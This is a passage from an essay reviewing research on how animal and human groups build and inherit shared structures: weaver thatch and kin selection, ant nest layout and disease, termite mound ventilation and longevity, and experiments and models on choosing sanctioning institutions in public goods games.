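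Colony members were not close relatives on average. Mean relatedness within a colony was 0.032 for all birds, 0.055 for males and 0.019 for females, compared with 0.5 for full siblings. If males built only to benefit random males in their colony, Hamilton's rule would require the total benefit to be more than 18 times the cost. But males tend to stay where they hatched, and males with chambers closer together tended to be more closely related. Relatedness among females did not depend on distance.

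Males made up 71.8 per cent of the 142 marked birds seen building and did 88.6 per cent of the 1,323 recorded bouts of work. Birds built mostly near their own chambers. On average, a bird did 60.8 per cent of its work above the quarter of the chambers nearest its own, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

Males that built were no more closely related to the colony as a whole than males that didn't, but they were more closely related to the males in the nearest quarter of the chambers. The difference was small (0.037, with a standard error of 0.015, on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis), but it remained when van Dijk and colleagues accounted for age.

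The researchers conclude that kin selection maintains the thatch, because a male that repairs the roof over his own chamber also shelters his relatives. Free riders are still common. On average, the researchers saw only 38.5 per cent of a colony's adults build, although some of the others may have built unobserved. Under this explanation, building can persist even if the birds don't exclude free riders, provided enough of the benefit goes to the builders and their kin.

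Van Dijk and colleagues doubt that the birds punish idlers. So many adults avoided the work that enforcement would be difficult, aggression during thatch-building was rare, and punishment would itself be a public good, since some birds would have to take on the burden of punishing. However, *Sociable Weavers Increase Cooperative Nest Construction after Suffering Aggression* (2016) reports an effect that enforcement would produce. For aggression to limit free riding, other birds would also need to attack idlers more than builders. Both mechanisms could operate in the same colony.

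Males with more relatives nearby were more likely to build, and related males associated with one another even after allowing for the distance between their chambers. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore reject the possibility that a male simply repairs his own roof and his relatives benefit because they live next door. Their argument is good but not conclusive, because a male surrounded by relatives may have a more secure place in the colony, and so may gain more from a sound roof himself. The study did not measure how much building improved a bird's own survival or breeding.

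Kinship doesn't predict building in every shared nest. Van Dijk and colleagues cite the only earlier study of the question, which found no link between relatedness and cooperative nest-building in the wasp *Ropalidia marginata*.

The weavers may be in a self-reinforcing loop like the one in Powers and colleagues' model of group size. A sound thatch could make it worthwhile for males to stay, their staying would keep relatives next to one another, and this would favour work on the thatch. The observations support the last two steps. The first still needs testing, which could be done by comparing how many young males leave after part of a nest collapses with how many leave intact nests nearby.

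### Nest layout and ant behaviour

Ant nests differ in layout as well as size, and the layout affects which ants meet. In *Modular nest structure influences activity cycle synchronisation in ant colonies*, a 2026 study, researchers housed 13 whole colonies of *Leptothorax acervorum* for six days in a nest with one large chamber and six days in a nest of equal area divided into an inner and an outer chamber. Automatic tracking of individually marked ants showed that the layout influenced how their activity cycles synchronized. Differences between colonies can't account for this effect because every colony lived in both nests. The order of the moves can't explain it either, since seven colonies began in the single chamber and six in the double one.

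Evidence from natural nests is less direct. Noa Pinter-Wollman reported in 2015 that harvester ant colonies sent foragers to food faster when their nests had more connections between chambers, while chamber volume made no difference. More connections could help ants spread news of food faster, but because the study compared natural nests, some other feature of a colony could affect both its digging and its foraging.

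Harvester ants in the desert lose water while they forage and need food to replace it. Earlier research had found that foragers decide whether to go out again based on encounters in a chamber just inside the entrance. Gordon (2025), in *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity*, excavated nests of *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* in New Mexico and watched active ones through a small video probe. The entrance chamber connected to one to six neighbouring chambers, which did not connect with one another. Ants that work outside gathered there each day during foraging. This suggests how a nest could regulate a colony's activity without any ant directing it, though Gordon did not alter the layout to see whether foraging changed.

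Entrances can also influence behaviour outside the nest. Lehue, Detrain and Collignon (2020), in *Nest Entrances, Spatial Fidelity, and Foraging Patterns in the Red Ant*, placed sugar feeders around wild nests of *Myrmica rubra*. Colonies with two clusters of entrances, at least 15 centimetres apart, spread their foragers more evenly among the feeders than colonies with one cluster did. Each ant kept returning to the first feeder it had found and to the entrance it had come from, so a second cluster gave the colony a second base for foraging.

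Behaviour can also shape the nest. *Foraging behaviour affects nest architecture in a cross-species comparison of ant nests* (O'Fallon, Drager and colleagues, 2023) combined published measurements of nests with 42 casts from two closely related species. A correlation between layout and foraging doesn't show which came first, because species that forage differently may also dig differently. The experiment with one-chamber and two-chamber nests avoids this problem because the researchers built the nests.

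### Digging after exposure to a fungus

Crowding in a nest helps disease spread, so a colony might benefit from changing the nest's layout when a disease arrives. Leckie, Andon and colleagues (2025) tested this with the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, in *Architectural immunity*. According to the University of Bristol's *Ants alter their nest networks to prevent epidemics, study finds*, groups of 180 workers dug in containers of soil for 24 hours. The researchers then added 20 more workers to each group. These newcomers carried fungal spores in one treatment but not in the other. All the ants dug for six more days while the researchers scanned the nests in three dimensions.

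The university mentions "two groups", which probably means two treatments, not just two nests. Mundo Agropecuario, an agricultural news outlet, gave the number of colonies as 20 in its report on the earlier preprint.

Leckie and colleagues report that exposed groups enlarged their nests faster, spaced the entrances farther apart and placed chambers less centrally. The tunnel network also changed in ways that should slow transmission. According to Refractor's *Ants also use social distancing when exposed to a pandemic*, the entrances were on average about 6 millimetres farther apart, and exposed ants spent more time on the surface.

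In simulations of disease spreading through the scanned nests, fewer ants received high, potentially lethal doses in nests dug after exposure than in control nests. When the simulated ants also isolated themselves, as infected ants often do, the isolation had a larger effect in the altered nests. The change in digging was measured in real ants, but its benefit was only simulated. A direct test would put fresh ants and the fungus into both kinds of nest and count the deaths.

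An earlier experiment produced a different result. Leclerc, Pinto Silva and Detrain (2018), in *Impact of soil contamination on the growth and shape of ant nests*, let small groups of *M. rubra* dig in a flat plate of sand, half of which contained spores of *Metarhizium brunneum*, the fungus that Leckie's team also used. The spores did not alter the overall course of digging. The two experiments used different species and nest shapes, and the earlier one had spores in the sand instead of on incoming ants. Ants may change their digging when nestmates are contaminated but not when the soil is, though neither experiment compared the two.

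### From behaviour to selection

Most of the ant studies show that a nest affects a colony's behaviour within the colony's lifetime. The two-chamber experiment is strong evidence of this, and the observations of entrances and foraging are weaker. The fungus experiment instead shows that ants adjust the nest to conditions inside the colony. None of these studies followed colonies over generations, so they can't show that a given layout makes the ants that dig it more common.

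We can learn more about selection by comparing living species. Hoggard, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Social Complexity and Nesting Habits*, extracted antimicrobial secretions from nine species of wasp and tested them on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Secretions from social species were 18 times as active as those from solitary ones. Secretions from species with paper nests were 11 times as active as those from species that dig burrows, and those from species with mud nests showed no activity.

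These differences fit the idea that a nest changes which traits are kept, because some nests may expose wasps to more disease than others. With only nine species, the effect of the nest is hard to separate from that of social life, and the two groups also branched off at different times in wasp evolution. *S. aureus* is best known as a human pathogen, so its response to the secretions may be a poor guide to how the pathogens that wasps face would respond. Even if the nest did select for better defences, those defences are not the traits wasps use to build it.

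Nowak and colleagues' comparison of eusocial groups comes closer to the fourth condition because it links the nest with the habit of staying together. Their model explains how this link could arise and why it might last, but it does not track the building trait itself, which it assumes in both solitary and social females.

Ant colonies clearly meet the first two conditions. Workers dig a nest that later workers inherit and resize as the colony changes. *Colony demographics shape nest construction in Camponotus fellah ants* reviews earlier studies of fixed-size ant groups, which found that digging levels off at a volume proportional to the number of ants. But a young queen who founds a colony alone doesn't inherit her mother's nest, so her colony has to build a new one.

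Ants also have less of a free-rider problem than the animals in the shared burrow or the weavers that share a thatch. Workers seldom breed, so an idle worker can't turn the effort she saves into many offspring, and poor digging mostly reduces the number of new queens and males that her colony sends out. Selection on digging should therefore act largely through differences between colonies. This makes the fourth condition plausible for ants, though current evidence doesn't establish it.

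Researchers could test whether nests favour the colonies that build them well. They could let colonies dig in identical soil and then measure how their daughter colonies dig. If daughters resembled their mothers even when foster workers had raised them, the layout would have a heritable basis. The researchers could then move some colonies into standard artificial nests and leave others in nests they had dug themselves. If good diggers produced more new queens than poor diggers in their own nests, but not in the standard ones, their advantage would come from the nests they had built.

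## Termite mounds

Termites a few millimetres long build mounds of soil several metres high. The best-studied builders belong to the Macrotermitinae, a subfamily that grows fungus for food. As in ant colonies, workers do not breed, which limits free riding. Researchers have measured how air moves inside these mounds and dated some that have stood for thousands of years.

Most of the mound is uninhabited. The queen, the young and a fungus of the genus *Termitomyces* live in a nest at the base, often underground. Workers carry dead plant material to the nest, where the fungus breaks it down into food, and they go up into the mound mainly to build and repair it. In *Odontotermes obesus*, a common species in southern Asia, a central chimney rises from the nest and connects with vertical channels just beneath the mound's surface.

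The fungus and the young need steady conditions. Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues (2025), in *Termite mound architecture and climate control*, report that nest temperatures vary by at most 4°C over a day, while the air outside varies by up to 20°C. In the African species *Macrotermes bellicosus*, the inner nest stays at about 30°C and its air is nearly saturated with moisture, according to *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*. Much of this stability comes from the mass of the soil, which warms and cools slowly.

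The colony also needs fresh air. By one estimate, two million termites, weighing 20 kilograms in total, consume 240 litres of oxygen a day. Nest air typically contains about 2 percentage points less oxygen than outside air, so each litre of fresh air supplies about 0.02 litres of oxygen, and the colony needs roughly 12,000 litres of fresh air a day. Diffusion through the tunnels is too slow to supply this much. King, Ocko and Mahadevan (2017), in *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation*, calculate that gas takes about four days to diffuse two metres, so the air itself has to flow.

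### How air moves through a mound

Martin Lüscher proposed in 1961 that the colony's heat drives a steady circulation of air. In this model, warm air rises from the nest through the central shaft, takes in fresh air near the surface, cools and sinks back through the outer channels. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard study*, the architects of the Eastgate Centre in Harare, built in 1996, copied this supposed termite mechanism for the building's ventilation.

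Later researchers proposed other causes of the airflow. *Climate control in termite mounds* (2024) describes Korb and Linsenmair's finding that outside heat drives the air in *M. bellicosus* mounds on the savanna by day, while the colony's heat drives it at night. J. Scott Turner, a biologist who studied *Macrotermes michaelseni* in southern Africa, argued that gusts of wind push air in and out. All of them inferred the airflow from indirect evidence, such as temperatures or the spread of an injected gas.

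King and colleagues measured the flow directly in 25 *O. obesus* mounds in Bangalore. This was difficult because the air moves only a few centimetres a second and termites plaster any foreign object with sticky soil, often within ten minutes. They built a probe from three glass beads in a row. A pulse of current heated the middle bead, and the outer beads detected which way the warm air drifted and how fast. Each reading took less than five minutes.

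The mound's outer channels warm and cool faster than its thick centre. During the day, air rises slowly in the warmer outer channels and sinks in the chimney. At night the circulation reverses, and the air in the outer channels moves faster than it did by day. The flow would stop if the whole mound settled at one temperature.

An abandoned mound had the same daily pattern, so King and colleagues concluded that the colony's heat was not a main cause. This case is the reverse of the removal test, because the structure remained without its builders. However, the night flow was considerably weaker than in live mounds. With only one abandoned mound, it is hard to tell whether the flow was weaker because the colony was missing or because the mound had a different shape.

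The same group then measured about 30 *M. michaelseni* mounds in Namibia, as they report in *Solar powered ventilation of African termite mounds*.

| | *O. obesus*, India | *M. michaelseni*, Namibia |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Mostly shaded, little wind | Direct sun, stronger wind |
| What drives the air | Daily warming and cooling | The same, plus uneven heating as the sun moves round the mound |
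| Carbon dioxide in the nest | Nearly 6 per cent by day, low at night | Close to 5 per cent day and night |

In Namibia, the temperature difference between an outer channel and the centre correlated well with the flow (0.76). Short-lived air movements inside the mound correlated with wind only when the wind exceeded about 3 metres per second. This is good evidence against wind as the main driver of the flow in the species for which Turner had proposed it. But the group measured in the dry season, and suggests that at other times of year termites may open tunnels that let the wind contribute more.

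Some researchers still favour wind as the explanation for ventilation in *O. obesus* mounds too. In *Bi-layered architecture facilitates high strength and ventilation in nest mounds*, Zachariah, Singh and colleagues (2020) describe a dense core inside a porous shell, and say the shell lets in enough wind to ventilate the mound. But King and colleagues found that even a powerful fan beside a mound didn't induce flow inside it.

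Pore size may explain part of this disagreement. King and colleagues give an average of about 5 micrometres, small enough to block wind while letting gases diffuse through. But Karibi-Botoye and colleagues, using X-ray scans, list about half a millimetre for the same species. Singh, Muljadi and colleagues (2019), in *The architectural design of smart ventilation and drainage systems in termite nests*, found that larger pores make nest walls 10 to 100 times more permeable.

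Karibi-Botoye and colleagues call solar-driven flow the most widely accepted explanation, but *Learning from Nature*, a November 2025 review, still attributes the circulation in closed mounds to the colony's heat. The direct measurements cover two species whose mounds are largely closed. In mounds with large vents, air may enter near the bottom and leave at the top.

### Building without a plan

No termite directs the construction of a mound. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites coordinate through the structure itself, a process he called stigmergy. If a worker carrying a pellet of soil is more likely to drop it on an existing heap than on bare ground, each pellet enlarges the heap and makes the next drop there more likely, so the heap can grow into a pillar.

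Identifying the cue that termites respond to has been harder. Many computer models assume that workers add a "cement pheromone" to the soil, a chemical that prompts others to build in the same place. Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, consider the evidence for this pheromone weak. Workers can recognize freshly deposited soil, but they may just be attracted to the general smell of the colony. There is some evidence that the queen of *Macrotermes subhyalinus* releases a different chemical that helps guide the building of her chamber.

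Termites might also respond to the shape of the surface. Calovi and colleagues reported in 2019 that termites gathered and worked in hollows, but their experiment did not distinguish digging from building, which termites often do side by side.

Facchini and colleagues supplied loose pellets so that termites could build without digging. They used *Coptotermes gestroi*, a wood-eating species that nests in soil. Each group of 50 workers and 5 soldiers received a damp clay disc 5 centimetres wide and pellets that the researchers had heated to remove any chemical marks. Most discs also had either two small pillars or a low wall. Cameras recorded where pellets disappeared and where they accumulated.

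Workers picked up pellets all over the disc but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the disc's edge. The tips were both the highest and the most sharply curved places, so the pillars alone could not separate the effect of height from that of curvature. The wall made this possible because its top was the same height throughout but more curved at the two ends. Workers concentrated their deposits at the ends in 7 of the 11 wall trials, which favours curvature over height, though not overwhelmingly.

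Curvature did not explain why termites also built at the edge of the disc, which the researchers had smoothed almost flat. But water evaporates quickly from both the edge and the tips. Water vapour spreads by diffusion close to a damp surface, and a droplet of radius *r* loses water per unit area at a rate proportional to 1/*r*. A rounded tip with a radius of 1 millimetre should therefore lose water about four times as fast per unit area as one with a radius of 4 millimetres.

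Facchini and colleagues tested where water evaporated by moistening identical, termite-free discs with a sodium bicarbonate solution. Salt collected on the tips and around the edge, closely matching where termites had built.

Termites therefore don't need a cement pheromone to choose where to start building. They might still use one later, but this would be hard to test because a fresh pellet is also damp. Curvature and evaporation coincided everywhere except at the disc's edge, so the evidence that termites sense evaporation comes mostly from that edge. Repeating the trials in nearly saturated air would test this more decisively, because evaporation would almost stop while the pillars kept their shape.

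The step from a clay disc to a mound is also large. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features*, by the same group, simulates the interconnected surfaces of tree nests. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* tests a related rule based on humidity, but a robot experiment can only show that such a rule works, not that termites follow it.

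Neither explains how a mound acquires a chimney and outer channels that ventilate the nest. Facchini and colleagues cite another model, in which air currents carry the colony's odour through the mound and the odour guides building. The airflow would then help shape the structure that produces it. Evaporation could also explain why termites quickly repair a hole, since dry air entering through it would make the damp soil around it a good place to drop pellets.

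### How long mounds last

A *Macrotermes* mound needs constant maintenance. Turner (2004) reports in *Extended physiology of an insect-built structure* that the mound loses about a cubic metre of soil to erosion each year and that workers replace it with soil from deep underground.

Abandoned mounds can stand for centuries. *Radiocarbon dating of large termite mounds of the miombo woodland of Katanga* (Erens, Boudin and colleagues, 2015) reports dates from two occupied and two abandoned mounds of *Macrotermes falciger* in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the abandoned mounds, the soil was older further down, as expected if termites had built upwards. Soil half a metre above the ground dated to between 2,119 and 2,335 years ago in a mound 6.3 metres high, and to between 684 and 796 years ago in one half that height. The dates from the occupied mounds were in no clear order, possibly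 because fresh carbon had leached down from the living nest.

Erens and colleagues, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Scientists have discovered a 2,200-year-old termite mound*, note that a queen rarely lives more than 20 years. The Science Explorer reports that termites used the larger abandoned mound regularly between the twelfth and fifteenth centuries. If they had lived there continuously until then, the mound would have housed at least about 80 successive queens. The larger of the occupied mounds stands on a base about 700 years old, and termites now live only in its upper part.

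Some inhabited mounds in Namaqualand, South Africa, have been active for 34,000 years, according to ABC News' *These oldest inhabited termite mounds have been active for 34,000 years*. The previous record was about 4,000 years, for mounds in Brazil. Bolander Lifestyle's *The world's oldest termite mounds found in South Africa* identifies the Namaqualand builder as the southern harvester termite, *Microhodotermes viator*. This species does not farm fungus, so these ages may not apply to the fungus-farming Macrotermitinae. Michele Francis, who led the study, says that colonies have lived in the mounds consistently. Radiocarbon dating can show that a mound is old and that termites were active there at several dates, but it could easily miss gaps between colonies.

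Later termites inherit old mounds, but dating the mounds doesn't establish whether they are related to the builders. A new queen might come from the same colony, or an unrelated pair might settle in an empty mound. Comparing DNA from termite remains in different layers, if enough survived, could help distinguish these possibilities.

### Extended phenotype or extended organism

Richard Dawkins considers a structure like the mound an extended phenotype, an effect of genes outside the body. Suppose a gene leads workers to build mounds with better ventilation, and colonies in such mounds send out more winged males and females to found new colonies. Many of these winged termites carry the gene, so it spreads. The mound matters to selection because it affects how well the genes that influence its construction spread.

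Many termites with different genes build the same mound, which complicates a genetic account of the mound. In *The Extended Phenotypics Institute*, an essay about an imaginary research centre in 2032, Dawkins answers that geneticists already study traits influenced by many genes in one body. He proposes an "artefact genetics" that would use the same mathematics for genes in several bodies. The imaginary centre's museum displays termite mound chimneys beside the heat-exchange organs of animals.

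Turner takes the comparison with organs more literally. He describes the mound as the colony's organ of gas exchange, and he calls the mound and colony together an extended organism. Although the mound is not alive, it functions as a lung, and the termites maintain it. The airflow measurements undermine Turner's explanation that wind drives the mound's gas exchange, but not his view that gas exchange is the mound's function. King and colleagues also compare the mound to an external lung.

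Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because genes can produce a mound that works well as an organ. For example, the spires of *M. michaelseni* mounds point towards the noon sun (*A Superorganism's Fuzzy Boundaries*, Natural History, 2002). Fagundes, Ordonez and Yaghoobian predict this tilt in *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds* (2020) by calculating the best shape for the local sunlight. The termites might have inherited a habit of building that way, or they might adjust the mound to the conditions they sense inside it.

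Dawkins's account predicts inherited differences in building, so colonies from different families should build somewhat different mounds even in the same soil and climate, and these differences should affect how many new colonies they produce. Turner's account emphasizes adjustment to present needs, so genetically similar colonies should build differently when their size or climate differs, and a colony should remodel its mound if its air supply changes.

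*M. bellicosus* builds tall, ridged mounds on the savanna and domes in the forest, which suggests that colonies adjust their mounds to the environment, though local genetic differences might also contribute. According to *Emergence of intercolonial variation in termite shelter tube patterns*, earlier studies had also found that differences between colonies were mainly caused by the environment and colony size.

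*Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities* compares two species that build side by side on the same grassland. *M. michaelseni* builds closed mounds, while *M. subhyalinus* builds open ones, which stay cooler. The paper also links the mounds to different species of fungus. The contrast suggests that the difference in building is inherited, but it doesn't show inherited differences between colonies within either species.

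Dawkins's account is compatible with termites adjusting how they build to suit conditions, since genes may determine those responses. But if colonies of a species had no inherited differences in building, selection could not currently be improving their mounds. Turner could still be right that the mound functions as an organ.

Dawkins's and Turner's accounts also differ on reused mounds. If unrelated termites often take over mounds, then on Dawkins's account selection should not favor colonies that spend effort making a mound outlast their own descendants, so any durability beyond that point should be a by-product. On Turner's account, an old mound can become part of the newcomers' physiology as soon as they maintain it, whoever built it.

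### What the mound selects for

Workers build and renew the mound, and later termites can inherit it, so it meets the conditions of building and persistence. The airflow studies also strongly suggest that the mound maintains the colony, because a large underground colony needs far more fresh air than diffusion through long tunnels can supply.

The mound may change which traits are kept, but this is less certain. Carbon dioxide in the nest can reach more than a hundred times its level outside, and King and colleagues were surprised that termites tolerate this. The gas may have selected for tolerance, much as acid in a flask selects for acid-tolerant bacteria. But some ants show similar tolerance, so the cause may be life in any crowded nest.

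Termites have a soft cuticle and dry out easily. Facchini and colleagues cite an experiment in which *Coptotermes formosanus* survived well at 98 per cent humidity but died within days at about 73 per cent or less. A mound that keeps the air moist could weaken selection for a more waterproof cuticle, which would make later generations more dependent on building. But moist wood and soil provide similar protection, so the soft cuticle is not evidence that mounds had this effect.

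Neither trait meets the fourth condition, since neither builds the mound or holds the colony together. Termites plausibly meet it in another way, because a well-ventilated nest can support more workers, who can build and repair a larger mound and rear more winged young. If good building is heritable, colonies that build well should found more new colonies, and selection would favour both building and the large, mostly non-breeding workforce it requires.

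Each step of this argument is reasonable, but the last step lacks evidence. The airflow studies did not count winged young, and the building experiments used small groups of workers that could not found new colonies. To test whether ventilation affects reproduction, researchers would need to reduce the ventilation of some mounds and compare how many winged young they produce with the number from similar, intact mounds. They would also need to know whether daughter colonies build like their parent colonies. Until then, the claim that the mound selects for the colony's organization is an inference from how the mound works.

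That inference is less secure because colonies can inherit old mounds, and a colony of poor builders might settle in one that better builders left behind. This advantage is limited because mounds lose soil every year, so the new occupants still have to repair them.

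## Groups that choose their own sanctions

Unlike termites, which can move into an old mound but can't discuss its design, people can propose changes to the rules they live under and ask whether their neighbours' rules work better. Farmers around Valencia, Murcia and Alicante, for example, have run their own irrigation systems for some 600 years, with rules about how much water each may take and when. Powers and Lehmann describe how an assembly of the irrigators makes these rules and pays guards from common resources to enforce them.

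Such a set of rules, with the means of enforcing them, is an institution. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, in *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, argue that the ability to negotiate rules let people replace the ones their physical surroundings imposed. *Explaining cooperative groups via social niche construction* likens this kind of social contract to the group structures that evolve among cells and animals. But unlike a gene for living in small groups, which spreads only through births, a rule can also spread when people copy it from a more prosperous group, when they move to that group, or when it conquers its neighbours. The traits that an institution keeps or eliminates may therefore be habits that one person adopts and drops several times.

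### Voting with the feet

Earlier experiments had shown that people contribute more to a public good when they can punish free riders, but in those experiments the researchers had imposed the option to punish. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach wanted to know whether people would choose it. They published their experiment in *Science* in 2006, and Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes it in detail. It had 84 players in seven sets of 12, who interacted anonymously for 30 rounds. Each round had three steps:

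1. Each player chose to join either a group with sanctions or a group without.
2. Each player received 20 units of money and could put any number of them into a common project. The researchers multiplied each group's total by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members.
3. Each player received another 20 units and saw what the others in the same group had contributed. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these units on one another. A unit of punishment took 3 units from its target, and a unit of reward gave its target 1.

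If everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, each player ends the round with 52 units. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40. If all 12 players are in one group and one contributes nothing while the other 11 contribute everything, the free rider ends with about 69 units and the others with about 49. If six of the others each spend one unit on punishment, the free rider drops to about 51, slightly less than it would have earned by contributing.

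| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

Nearly half of the players who chose sanctions at the start contributed at least 15 units, and about three quarters of these high contributors also punished others. These punishers made up only 13 per cent of all players, but they punished so heavily that free riders in their group earned about 30 units in the first round, compared with 50 in the group without sanctions. Punishment reduced the earnings of both the punishers and the punished, so the group with sanctions began with lower earnings.

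### Payoffs, imitation and a norm of punishing

After each round, the players saw what everyone in both groups had earned. Free riding in the group without sanctions was more profitable at first, and more players did it in the second round. Contributions there then collapsed, leaving free riders little to exploit. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, so a player who cared only about money had reason to move.

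The same people behaved differently in the two groups. When players moved to the group with sanctions, 80 per cent raised their contribution, and 27 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71 per cent reduced their contribution.

Earnings explain why newcomers contributed but not why they punished. If others are willing to punish, a player earns most by contributing and leaving the punishing to them, which economists call second-order free riding. Yet 63 per cent of players always punished someone immediately after switching to the group with sanctions. Gürerk interprets this as conformity to a norm that the first punishers had established. Some of these players may instead have wanted to punish all along but lacked the means in the other group. Assigning newcomers at random to groups where punishment was common or rare would help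 separate the two explanations.

Conformity didn't need to be strong, because punishing became cheap. As contributions rose, fewer players deserved punishment and more players shared the expense. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as high contributors who didn't.

In Gürerk's follow-up experiments, a group that could only punish did as well as one with both sanctions, but in a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and fell to low levels. Contributors tended to reward other contributors, which did little to change the free riders' behavior. In another version, players who had learned the results of earlier sessions were less reluctant to join the punishing group and reached full cooperation sooner. This suggests that much of the initial reluctance came from not expecting to benefit from sanctions, since information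 should have done less to overcome a simple dislike of punishment.

### A larger replication

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European laboratories, using the original software and translating the instructions where necessary. Before collecting data, they set three criteria for the last round. First, a majority had to choose sanctions in significantly more than half of the sets, and at least 75 per cent of all players had to choose them. Second and third, contributions and earnings each had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without.

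| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last contribution, with / without | Last earnings, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 / 3.0 | 48.0 / 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 / 3.4 | 50.6 / 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 / 2.1 | 49.1 / 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
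| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |

Five laboratories met all three criteria. Oxford missed the first and third, and Warsaw only the third. The movement towards sanctions is therefore a solid finding, but the initial aversion to them is not, since more than half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round. Valencia is odd because almost everyone there ended up in the group with sanctions but contributed only about half of their money.

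The norm of punishing may also have been weaker than it first appeared. According to Gürerk, about 42 per cent of players in the group with sanctions made high contributions and punished during the last 20 rounds. Lo Iacono and colleagues calculate from the same experiment that about 22 per cent of high contributors punished, though they average over all rounds and may count punishers differently. In their own laboratories, the share ranged from 16 to 30 per cent.

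In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) report that players in public goods experiments widely punish people who cooperate, not only free riders. Where this is common, a group with sanctions could discourage the cooperation it encouraged in most of these laboratories. Lo Iacono and colleagues cancelled planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi because of the pandemic, and they warn against extending their conclusions to places with other cultural traditions.

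### Paying for punishment in advance

The players in these experiments punished one another directly, after seeing who had contributed. People can also pay for enforcement beforehand, as when they fund a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) uses a mathematical model to compare the first arrangement, called peer punishment, with the second, called pool punishment.

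People in the model tend to copy whoever earns more. In the main simulations, five people at a time, drawn from a population of 100, can join a common project. Each contributor gives 1 unit, which triples in value and goes to the other participants in equal shares. Someone who stays out earns 1 unit whatever the others do, and a pool punisher pays a further 0.7 into a fund for fining free riders. If everyone followed the same strategy, their incomes would be:

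- 2 for peer punishers, who have nobody to punish
- 1.3 for pool punishers, who pay for enforcement anyway
- 1 for people who stay out
- 0 for free riders

Pool punishment makes second-order free riders easy to identify, although it looks wasteful compared with peer punishment. Under peer punishment, when everyone contributes, nobody can tell a punisher from someone who would never punish. Non-punishers can then become common by chance, which allows free riders to invade. With a pool, anyone who hasn't paid is visible from the start, and the pool can fine them too.

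Sigmund and colleagues calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run if people always copy better earners and rarely change strategy at random. For a population of 100, their formulas give these shares:

| Punishers present | Second-order free riders not punished | Second-order free riders punished |
|---|---|---|
| Pool punishers only | 14% are pool punishers | All are pool punishers |
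| Peer punishers only | 94% are peer punishers | 94% are peer punishers |
| Both kinds | 95% are peer punishers | All are pool punishers |

Neither kind of punishment becomes established if everyone has to join the project, because free riders take over and a lone punisher can't displace them. If people can stay out, free riding eventually drives participants away. A few contributors can then restart the project and earn more than those outside, and each restart gives punishers another chance.

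A pool that fines people who don't pay into it selects very directly for its own upkeep, because the fines make paying in worthwhile. This mechanism alone could support a useless rule as easily as a useful one. In the model, the option to stay out and earn 1 unit prevents that, because the pool must leave its members with more. But Sigmund and colleagues do not specify how people set up the pool or who supervises its enforcers.

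### Dividing a common fund

In Powers and Lehmann's model, a group also decides how much to spend on enforcement. Members can join a shared activity, such as irrigation, or stay out. Those who join bear a small cost to negotiate the rules, and the cooperators among them contribute to a common fund. The group spends a fraction *h* of the fund on technology that lets the land support more people, and the rest on punishing free riders. Each person has a preferred value of *h*, and the group adopts the average.

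Let *n*c be the number of cooperators and *n*f the number of free riders. Each cooperator gives up *C* in reproduction to add *B* to the fund. Cooperators then do better than free riders when

(1 − *h*) × *B* × *n*c / *n*f > *C*

Powers and Lehmann mostly use *B* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.1. If the group spends 15 per cent of the fund on enforcement, cooperators have the advantage once they make up about 43 per cent of participants. If it spends only 1 per cent, they need to make up about 92 per cent.

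Money spent on enforcement can't go into irrigation, however. The number of people the land can support is

*K* = 20 + 300 × (1 − e^(−0.0075 × *h* × *B* × *n*c))

With 20 cooperators and *h* at 0.85, *K* rises from 20 to about 52. The group can then grow, which adds contributors to the fund and increases *K* again. In the simulations, *K* reached about 200. When Powers and Lehmann raised the maximum benefit of the technology tenfold, groups grew from 20 people to about 1,000. Cooperators generally needed small groups to get started, but they stayed common after their groups grew.

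This outcome depends on having more than one group. In a single large group, everyone experiences the same rules, so a person with a sensible preference for *h* gains no advantage. The average preference drifts at random until the group spends too little on enforcement. Free riders then replace cooperators, and people who stay outside replace the free riders, who still spend resources negotiating ineffective rules. With 50 groups, those with better rules grow larger and send out more migrants, who bring their preferences to other groups. The preferred *h* settled between about 0.8 and 0.9 without any group having to defeat another.

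The fund covers the cost of enforcement, so punishers don't lose by punishing. Powers and Lehmann consider this more realistic than costly peer punishment, for which they find little evidence outside the laboratory. In the Spanish irrigation systems, monitors could keep a third of the fine from any offender they caught. Monitors in three Japanese villages could demand money and sake from people who broke the rules for using common land.

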